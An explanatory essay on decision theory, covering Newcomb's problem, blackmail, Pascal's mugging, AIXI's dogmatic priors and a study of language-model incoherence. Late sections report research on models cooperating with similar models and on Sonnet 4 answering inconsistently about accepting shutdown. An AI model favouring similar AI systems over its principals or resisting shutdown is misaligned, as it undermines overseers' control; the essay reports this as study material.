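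The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies in separate rooms. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal theorist and her copy both defect, because neither's choice affects the other's. A functional theorist cooperates, because the same procedure produces both choices.

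Evidential theorists also cooperate, but they run into trouble with a medical example. Imagine that smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival $1,000,000. In the extreme case where everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, smokers average $11,000 and non-smokers $990,000, exactly as in Newcomb's problem. An evidential theorist therefore avoids smoking, though this can't remove a lesion. Causal and functional theorists smoke. (Some defenders of evidential theory reply that the agent can notice her craving, and that once she knows about it, her choice tells her nothing more about the lesion.)

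At the cash machine, a hitchhiker who follows causal or evidential decision theory does not pay. He already knows that he is in the city, so paying would neither cause his rescue nor be evidence of it. A hitchhiker who follows functional decision theory pays, because the driver's prediction depended on what the hitchhiker's decision procedure would do at the cash machine.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare Parfit's hitchhiker to Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other box even after seeing that both are full. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, although the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares think this shows that such intuitions are worth little. But someone who pays the driver may be keeping a promise to a person who saved his life, and he has made no promise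 to the predictor.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box often ask those who take both why they aren't rich. David Lewis replies on behalf of causal decision theorists in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argues that those who take both never had a choice about whether to get the million, because the predictor had already left it out of the box and gave it only to people it expected to choose irrationally by taking one box.

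Lewis wanted everyone to agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever the correct theory of rationality is, but he admitted that his opponents can consistently deny it. If a predictor convincingly announces a large reward for a certain choice, making that choice is good news about the agent's wealth, which makes it rational by their evidential standards. So a predictor can't openly reward choices that are irrational by those standards. Lewis called this a standoff, and Adam Bales agrees in *Richness and rationality* (2018) that the argument from wealth doesn't settle the matter.

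Wealth alone doesn't show that an agent is rational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a blog post, imagines a reward for sincerely believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument. The reward wouldn't make the argument any better. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case, in which a predictor rewards people for always choosing the alphabetically first option. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor is different, because she rewards anyone she expects to leave the $1,000 behind, however they reach that decision.

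That answers the charge that the problem is rigged against a particular way of thinking, but not Lewis's complaint that the reward was already unavailable to him when he chose.

### The Bomb case

The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents a case where functional decision theory seems absurd. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted the agent would take the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying she expected the agent to take the right box, so there is a bomb in the left. The agent is alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her actions again.

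Causal and evidential theorists pay the $100. A follower of functional decision theory takes the left box and burns to death.

An agent who would take the left box even with a bomb in it will almost always find no bomb and save $100. She dies only if the predictor errs, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁴. An agent who would take the right box always loses $100. Before the predictor acts, the first policy is therefore better on average, unless the agent values her life at more than $10²⁶. Whether anyone should trade money against such a tiny probability of death is a separate problem. With a less reliable predictor, functional decision theory gives the ordinary answer, which is to pay the $100. For example, an agent who values her life at $10 million should pay if the predictor errs more than once in 100,000 times.

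MacAskill objects that the agent is choosing after the prediction, when she can already see the bomb. He thinks any acceptable theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one.

Abram Demski, who works on related theories, replied in the comments that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. The agent should then be judged by how well her policy does on average, using the probabilities from before the prediction. MacAskill had worried that this would force someone who once expected to prefer avocado to eat an avocado sandwich even after learning that she prefers hummus. Demski answered that the best policy from the start is "eat whichever you turn out to like". Learning about the filling doesn't normally affect which sandwiches are on offer, whereas in the Bomb case,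 what the agent would do on seeing a bomb affects whether there is one.

Another commenter pointed out that if the predictor simulated an agent who saw no bomb, the real agent can safely decide to take the right box whenever she sees one, because that decision did not affect the prediction. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) closes this loophole by specifying that the predictor considered what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. The follower of functional decision theory then has to take the left box.

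Causal theorists also have an embarrassing case. Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow, and will be waiting there. The man can pay $1 for a random coin that Death can't predict, and using it to choose the city would give him a 50% chance of living. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a causal theorist refuses the coin because he treats Death's location as fixed while he considers each city, and so acts as if he already has at least a 50% chance. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares use further cases to argue against both older theories. MacAskill still thinks the advice in the Bomb case is worse than anything the older theories recommend.

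### Blackmail and miserable children

Blackmail is a more realistic test. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a blackmailer can ruin herself and her victim, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she has a 0.09% chance of mistakenly targeting someone who would refuse, that person loses only $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for someone who would pay. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse even after receiving a threat that was plainly a mistake.

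Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), calls this kind of advice insane. If you are being blackmailed and paying $1 once would save you from ruin, he argues, "Of course you should pay!", because it is too late to avoid the blackmail. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Schwarz also disputes that followers of functional decision theory do better. Once the threat has arrived, the victim who pays is much better off than the one who refuses. The refuser has an advantage only if we count the occasions when nobody threatened him.

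In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant having no children, the man would probably never have been born, and he values existing even in misery. Under the theory, he should therefore have children, and his life is much worse than a causal theorist's would be. One commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepted this result.

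Functional decision theory also requires the agent to reason about something mathematically impossible, since a procedure that outputs "refuse" could no more have output "pay" than 34 + 42 could have been 77. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, though they note that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible. MacAskill adds that most predictors don't model anyone's decision procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where people come from. This looks like a mere correlation, so under functional decision theory everyone should apparently take both boxes.

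Schwarz would get the same benefits by changing what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse even if he follows causal decision theory, and blackmailers will leave him alone. The shopkeeper's temper works the same way. An onlooker who saw only the refusal couldn't tell whether the person had unusual desires or an unusual theory of choice. But pride changes the agent's objective, so refusing no longer goes against it.

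### Act, policy or design

The two sides mostly agree about who ends up with what in these cases. They disagree about where to apply the word "rational":

- **The act:** given what the agent knows now, which option will serve her objective best? In the Bomb case, the right box.
- **The policy:** before anyone predicted anything, which rule for responding to situations had the best average result? If the predictor considered what she would do on seeing the bomb, the rule that takes the left box.
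- **The design:** what kind of agent should an engineer build for the world it will live in? This depends on how often it will meet reliable predictors, what they reward, and how much computation each design needs.

Lewis, Parfit, MacAskill and Schwarz judge the act directly, but they can all accept that a different kind of agent might do better. MacAskill proposes using causal decision theory to evaluate acts, people and rules separately. Defecting against a copy can then be the right act, even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so no single thing is both.

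Yudkowsky and Soares won't separate the verdicts this way. A causal theorist who expected to meet predictors would, if she could, make herself stop using causal decision theory in those cases. They think a theory that recommends its own replacement is a poor candidate for the correct one. Some causal theorists accept that consequence. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) maintains that decision theory is only about which decisions are sensible, not about good dispositions or how to program an AI. A commenter objected that this settles the dispute by definition.

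The dispute isn't purely verbal, because the agent in front of the bomb still has to take one of the boxes. But the claim that an agent can benefit from being one that acts against its own interest doesn't depend on which side is right. Parfit and Schwarz accept it while calling the acts irrational. Except in cases like Kate's, the benefit depends on other people detecting the agent's policy and treating the agent better because of it. If a blackmailer can't predict whether his victim will refuse, a policy of refusing does nothing to prevent the loss that the victim takes by refusing.

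### What language models choose

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems like these and put them to language models. Some of the questions have an uncontroversial answer, while others divide decision theorists. The models' views differed considerably, and those that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to lean more towards evidential decision theory.

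*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions of this kind to measure how similar two models are. One question is what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Another is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before facing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The similarity score is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer, which would be about 34.1% if both answered at random. The paper reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate.

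Evidential and functional decision theorists would both expect similarity to matter, but cooperating with a similar partner doesn't show that a model reasons as they do. It might have learned from human writing that people should be kind to their own group. A better test would be to tell the model that its partner is similar in ways that are irrelevant to the choice, such as having the same name, and check whether it still cooperates.

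## Where does ideal reasoning lead when probabilities are tiny or starting beliefs are strange?

An agent that calculates correctly can still do things that people find absurd, even when nobody is trying to predict it. This can happen when it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous prize, or when it reasons correctly from odd starting beliefs.

### Pascal's mugging

A stranger asks you for €5. In return, he promises to use magic tomorrow to give you something you would value at 10¹⁵ units, where one unit is the value of €1. You think the chance that he can and will do this is 1 in 10¹². His promise has an expected utility of 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹² = 1,000 units, and it costs you 5. If you maximise expected utility, you have to pay him.

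You will almost certainly get nothing. If you met a new stranger like this every second, you would wait nearly 32,000 years on average before one kept his promise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging". According to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger in his version threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. A policy of ignoring threats might deal with that version, but not with one where the mugger makes an offer instead.

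In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), the victim is Blaise Pascal, who had argued that a chance of eternal life in heaven outweighs any earthly loss. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for it. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so he expects to gain 100 days for the one he gives up, and he hands over the wallet. Every number in the offer is finite, so he can't blame the paradoxes of infinity, as he had hoped. He accepts because his utility function has no upper limit, which means that however many happy days he has, twice as many are twice as good.

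### Fifty thousand good deals

Philosophers call a willingness to accept such offers "fanaticism" or "recklessness". Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines a fanatic as someone who thinks that for any sure good, however large, and any probability, however small, there is a finite prize big enough that a gamble offering it at that probability is better than the sure good. Fanaticism applies to disasters too. According to Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

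It's easy to say that Pascal should keep his wallet, but harder to find a principle that justifies it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

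Accepting every swap is reckless, but refusing one is "timid", because it means that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in probability. The only alternative is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which violates transitivity. Any agent with transitive preferences will therefore do something that seems unreasonable, because people's judgements about each swap conflict with their judgement about the whole series.

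Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism. He imagines you have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One will certainly save a life by preventing malaria. The other studies whether positronium, a form of matter, could run blissful minds forever, and your donation has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many such minds. If value adds up across lives without limit, the research has the higher expected value, even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

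He admits that fanaticism conflicts with his own intuition, but he gives reasons to distrust that intuition. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Many people also consider a 1% risk of permanent harm from an operation no worse than no risk at all. These mistakes make intuition weak evidence against fanaticism, but they aren't evidence for it.

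A common argument for maximising expected value is that it produces better results in the long run. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that nobody lives long enough to expect to win a bet like Pascal's. Wilkinson replies that moral choices are different because countless people make them, so even fanatical choices will produce better results overall if enough people make them. For odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, this requires far more decisions than people on Earth will ever make, but he thinks the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers.

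### Putting a ceiling on utility

Pascal could refuse the mugger if he had a bounded utility function. Suppose nothing can be worth more than a million units to him. A 1 in 10¹² chance of anything is then worth at most a millionth of a unit, which is less than the value of his wallet.

Beckstead and Thomas show what this costs. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would take you almost to the ceiling, and you can choose between two bets on a fair coin:

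| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Second bet | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If your utility has a low enough ceiling, you should choose the first bet. The extra years add almost no utility, so an even chance of one more second of misery outweighs them.

If the value of the whole world had a ceiling, how much it matters to help hundreds of millions of very poor people would depend on how well things went long ago in distant galaxies. Wilkinson adds that an agent who values things this way may accept a gamble when a few lives are at stake and refuse it when every number is a trillion times larger. He finds this incoherent if the numbers already measure value.

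The ceiling doesn't even rule out betting on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report a wonderful past but can't exclude an unlikely conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the past was wonderful, the world is already near the ceiling, so further improvements add little value. An action that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, may therefore be better than one that helps everyone if it isn't.

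### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could also avoid this problem by treating any probability below some threshold, say 1 in 100,000, as zero. The simplest version of this rule fails because outcomes can be divided as finely as we like. A 50% chance of ten happy years includes a vast number of slightly different possible lives, each with a probability below the threshold, so the agent would ignore them all.

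Beckstead and Thomas repair this by having the agent rank the outcomes and ignore the best ones if their combined probability is below the threshold, and likewise the worst, except to break ties. But the agent still treats two nearly identical probabilities very differently. If its utility has no ceiling, it gives a mugger nothing when it believes him with probability 0.000009, just under the threshold, but at 0.000011, just over it, he can get anything it owns by promising enough. The agent also rates saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just under the threshold no higher than saving one life with a probability just over it.

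### Doubting the mugger

A third escape is to believe bigger promises less. Bostrom's Pascal does this at first, giving the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning ten times the money but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times as much. *Counting on numbers*, Baumann's (2009) reply to Bostrom, takes up this point. If the probability that a promise of N units will be kept is never more than 1 in N, no promise has an expected value above one unit, and Pascal should never pay five.

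Such a steep fall is hard to justify. A promise of 10³⁰ units is less credible than one of 10¹⁵, but not obviously a quadrillion times less credible. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of a claim in proportion to how many people it would put in your power. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's objection that this could penalise claims that are probable enough to take seriously. Someone who starts at a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ might have to keep doubting the mugger even after watching him do real magic for hours.

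*Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* describes a man in a pub who asks for a pint. His argument uses plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and a tiny chance that small acts affect it, rather than magic. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Jeffrey Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story by having a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. This is sensible, but a fixed allowance won't protect him, because the mugger can always raise his offer.

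### Knowing that you will change your mind

Wilkinson's most surprising argument concerns things the agent can't affect, such as how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. It involves an agent that prefers one unit of value for certain to a 1% chance of 1,000 units. (Most people would take that gamble, but the same reasoning works for much smaller probabilities.) The agent cares about the total value of the world, including the past, and is very unsure how good the past was.

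If all values are whole numbers, the certain unit brings the total up to a given target only when the rest of the world falls short by exactly one unit. The prize does so when the rest falls short by anything from one unit to 1,000. If the agent's uncertainty is spread widely enough, the second case is more than 100 times as likely as the first. The gamble is then more likely than the certain unit to reach the target, even though it pays off only 1% of the time.

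With the right kind of uncertainty about how good the past was, the gamble offers a better chance than the certain unit of reaching every achievable level of total value, so the agent should take it. But the agent already knows that if it first spent years on archaeology and learned exactly how good the past was, it would go back to preferring the certain unit, whatever it had learned. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

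Fanatics also have a similar problem. In the St Petersburg gamble, a ticket pays 2 units with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. Each possible payout adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Whatever her ticket turns out to pay, a fanatic will want to exchange the payout for a fresh ticket. She knows this in advance, even though the two tickets are exactly alike. Beckstead and Thomas construct a version of this gamble for any reckless agent, whether or not it uses expected utility. So Wilkinson's argument from changes of mind doesn't clearly favour the fanatic.

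Beckstead and Thomas also imagine reckless descendants of ours who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build a finite utopia, but they use almost all their resources to look for infinite value instead, and they keep looking even as they become more certain that they won't find it.

### AIXI, an ideal agent

Whether Pascal should doubt the mugger depends partly on what he believed before they met. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence. AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000, includes the most ambitious attempt to specify a prior for all purposes.

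At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It works like this:

1. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate.
2. It gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A 10-bit environment gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about a millionth, so simple worlds start out more probable.
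3. It compares what each environment predicted with what has happened, and shifts weight to those that predicted well.
4. For every policy, it calculates the expected future reward, averaged over the environments by weight. Distant rewards count for less.
5. It takes the next action of the best policy, sees what happens, and returns to step 3.

In symbols, the weighted mixture of environments is

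ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e | a), summed over all environments ν,

where ν(e | a) is the probability of receiving the observations and rewards e in environment ν after the actions a. AIXI is then the policy

π* = argmax V(π, ξ), taken over all policies π,

where V(π, ξ) is the expected discounted reward from following π if the mixture ξ describes the world. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a standard for thinking about agents and not as a design.

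The problem is in step 2, because a program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of a "universal Turing machine", a simple general-purpose computer. This choice matters little for pure prediction, since changing the machine changes the limit on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar guarantee holds for an agent that has to act.

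### The agent that never tries the other lever

Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.02 every time, and the right gives 1. To keep AIXI on the left lever forever, Leike and Hutter's method adds an environment to the mixture. This environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as AIXI pulls left. If AIXI ever pulls right, it receives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.

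If hell has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture, AIXI believes with probability 100/101 that pulling right leads to hell. Even if the right lever would otherwise give the maximum reward, pulling it is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. The left lever is worth 0.02, so AIXI pulls it.

Experience can't correct this belief, because both parts of the mixture make the same predictions while AIXI pulls left, so their relative weights never change. Only pulling right would reveal the truth. Meanwhile, AIXI learns to predict the left lever's rewards perfectly.

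Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior", and they can construct one for any policy that a computer can follow. AIXI will stick to the policy unless it expects very little reward from it. For example, if the task is to predict a string of bits and the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI would score 1/3, while random guessing would score 1/2.

Another bad prior makes every action look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computation, from acting at all.

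### When every policy is optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies there.

No policy B can beat policy A in this way. If the two differ, at some point they must choose different actions. Some computable environment leads the agent to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if it does what A would do and 0 forever if it doesn't, so B does worse than A there. Even an agent that does nothing is therefore Pareto optimal.

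A measure of intelligence that Hutter devised with Shane Legg has a related weakness, because its scores depend on the choice of prior. It averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, using the same kind of weights as AIXI. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior as AIXI. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior and the measure doesn't, AIXI's score can be almost as low as possible. With some priors in the measure, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible.

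So we learn very little from calling AIXI's behaviour optimal until someone has specified and defended its prior. An onlooker who sees the agent pull the left lever for the millionth time will think it a fool, although it has made no error in its calculations. Like the woman who poured petrol into her glass, it acts reasonably on a faulty belief. But if her bottle smelled of petrol, she had overlooked some evidence, whereas AIXI has used all the evidence it has.

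### Can anyone defend a prior?

One reply is that the dogmatic prior is contrived and a natural choice of machine would avoid it. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines that produce such priors are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation has no stable answer.

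A more practical proposal is to accept a machine only if short programs can translate between it and some ordinary reference machine. In the lever example, 7 extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one. Translating the other way requires a description of the dogmatic policy, but "always pull left" is short. The proposal would therefore exclude complicated dogmas more easily than simple ones, and somebody still has to choose the reference machine.

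Another reply is to restrict the environments. If no mistake is permanent and the agent looks far enough ahead, an agent that reasons like AIXI does learn to act optimally in a large class of simple environments. Assuming that no mistake is permanent rules out hell, which is reasonable for a card game but not for driving on a mountain road, where a mistake can be fatal.

### Why exploration looks pointless

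The remaining reply is to make the agent explore. Some exploration is worthwhile by the agent's own estimates. Suppose it has 100 pulls to divide between two levers. One gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The agent has never tried the other, which it thinks has a 10% chance of always giving 0.9 and a 90% chance of always giving nothing.

- If it never tries the new lever, it gets 50.
- If it tries the new lever once and then uses the better one, it averages 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 49.5 = 53.55.

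Nine times out of ten, an onlooker will see the agent give up 0.5 and get nothing in return. The onlooker would be right to object if only one pull were left, because the new lever would then be worth only 0.09.

An agent with a dogmatic prior needs to explore even when its own beliefs make exploring look pointless. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks one environment at random, using its current weights as probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. At the left lever, it has about a 1% chance at each draw of picking a world without hell, and it might then try the right lever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding this kind of exploration to AIXI, which might otherwise never learn to act optimally.

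Leike and Hutter consider a standard that doesn't depend on the prior. An agent is "weakly asymptotically optimal" if the average gap between its expected reward and the best available shrinks to zero over time, in every computable environment. AIXI fails this test, but BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore with extra exploration, passes it. (A stricter standard, on which the gap itself must shrink to zero, is impossible for any agent to meet in all these environments.)

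But an agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap where every action is equally bad, because the standard compares it with the best it could do from where it is now. BayesExp also has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In the example with 100 pulls, suppose there is also a 10% chance that trying the new lever ends the game with nothing, leaving an 80% chance that it's merely useless. Trying it once now averages 0.1 × 90 + 0.8 × 49.5 = 48.6, less than the 50 from never trying it. So an agent that trusts its estimates will leave the lever alone, while one that must explore everything will eventually pull it.

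## Do AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable?

AIXI and the paperclip maximiser act strangely because of what they believe or want, and they would act the same way again in the same situation. Real AI systems are less consistent. If a language model answers the same question by recommending one treatment in the morning and the opposite one in the afternoon, a hidden goal isn't needed to explain the change. The argument that an optimal agent can look irrational applies to a real system only to the extent that the system resembles such an agent, so it matters whether AI systems come to resemble one as they become more capable.

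Developers first train language models to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of human writing, so the models don't start out with goals. *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a forum post from the early days of GPT-4, argues that any rationality such a model has is imitated from that writing and is therefore brittle. It suggests that an AI "might not want anything at all, it might just do things." For example, a model that learns chess only by predicting the next move gets the same reward whether its side wins or loses. A model can also switch from imitating a sensible person to imitating an angry one, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did with one user.

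That is a fair description of the first stage of training. Developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting things right and should push it towards behaving as if it had a goal. Researchers can try to measure how far models have moved in that direction.

### The hot mess theory

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the "hot mess theory" and tested it with a small survey. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, describes how the survey worked.

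Four people listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, famous humans and human institutions. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains what the thing does and how little it undermines itself. None of these people knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and institutions alike, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

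The survey records the opinions of eleven people. As Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged, they may have ranked clever creatures as less coherent because they understood less of what those creatures were doing. If so, the survey measured perceived irrationality, and a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but rank below it because people couldn't tell what the crow was doing.

The survey question also conflated having many projects with having projects that undermine each other. A single goal probably describes Google less well now than when it had ten employees, but the company can do far more.

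### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with a measurement. They put the same question to the same model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the separate answers scatter around that average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy has only bias. If it reads two kilos too heavy half the time and two kilos too light the other half, it has only variance. The formulas are:

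Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance ÷ Error

An error-incoherence of 0% means that the model makes the same errors every time. At 100%, its answers are right on average and all its error is scatter. Because this is a share of the error, it doesn't show how large the error is, as these two invented models illustrate:

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
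| Better model | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% |
| Worse model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |

The better model is more accurate and its answers vary less. Its error-incoherence is still more than three times as high as the weaker model's, because its bias is lower by a larger proportion than its variance.

For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the formula works with the probabilities that a model gives to the options:

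Error = D(y ‖ f̄) + the average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here *f* is the set of probabilities from one attempt, *f̄* is a kind of average over all the attempts, and *y* gives the correct option a probability of 1. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance.

On a single test that a model either passes or fails, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, which is how likely a model that has just failed would be to pass if it tried again. Suppose a model writes a piece of software 30 times and passes a certain test 27 times. Its average score is 0.9, so the bias part is 0.1² = 0.01, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the error-incoherence is 0.09 ÷ (0.01 + 0.09) = 90%. If it passes only 3 times, the same calculation gives 10%.

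Over many tests, the measure depends on how the failures are spread. A model that always passes half the tests and always fails the rest scores 0%, while a model that passes each test half the time scores 50%, even though their total error is the same.

### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

The main models in the study were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. All date from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. They answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept being switched off.

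On all these tasks, the models' errors were more inconsistent when they reasoned for longer. Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how much text the models produced while thinking, or by how many actions they took, and error incoherence rose from the shortest group to the longest.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty, rather than length, could explain the inconsistency. To check this, the researchers split attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was clearly higher in the longer half. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency, since an attempt may run long because the model has already become confused. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

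Model size had no uniform effect on consistency. Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the larger ones were more accurate at every level of difficulty.

Whether errors became more consistent as the models grew depended on question difficulty. On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of the smaller models, although this trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at about the same rate for easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly for the hard ones. Two older families, Gemma3 and Llama3, mostly followed the same pattern, except for Llama3 on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

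The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to copy a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended up closer to that point. As the networks grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent can't use it to correct an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a customer's database.

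When asked a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. The researchers picked this example because it was among the most extreme cases of inconsistency. Still, someone who asked only once would have learned very little about the model's view on being switched off.

### What the critics said

Because of this, Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI will often look like industrial accidents, and less often like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

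In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that the "Hot Mess" paper used "incoherence" for a technical quantity and then relied on the word's ordinary meaning. In his example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent because practically all of its error is variance, even though it hardly ever goes wrong. He sees no reason to think that such a model couldn't pursue goals that are bad for people. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

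A commenter added that the best policy in many games is partly random. For example, Alice, the poker player, should bluff with half of her worthless hands. If an examiner marked checking as the correct play with those hands, she would get an error-incoherence of 50% even though she played perfectly.

The bias term has a similar weakness, because somebody has to supply the right answer. An examiner who scored moves by points would mark AlphaGo's safe moves as consistently wrong. A model that always answered a question correctly would also be marked consistently wrong if the answer key had a mistake on that question. The researchers presumably used exam questions and software tests because the measure is only as good as its target.

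RobertM also thinks the results on model size lean the other way. By his count, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' in most groups of questions. With Gemma3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose slightly in the hardest. Another commenter disputed this count because comparisons between the leading models go in both directions. Nobody in the exchange established a steady trend either way.

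Models can become less coherent even as they finish longer tasks (the evaluation organisation METR tracks how long). Some commenters went further than the evidence allows, including one who found this ridiculous when companies are competing to build models that finish ever longer tasks. Suppose a single slip ruins a task of 1,000 steps. A model that slips once in 1,000 steps will finish it 37% of the time, and one that slips once in 10,000 steps will finish it 90% of the time. Error-incoherence equals the pass rate in a case like this, so the far more capable model has the higher incoherence score.

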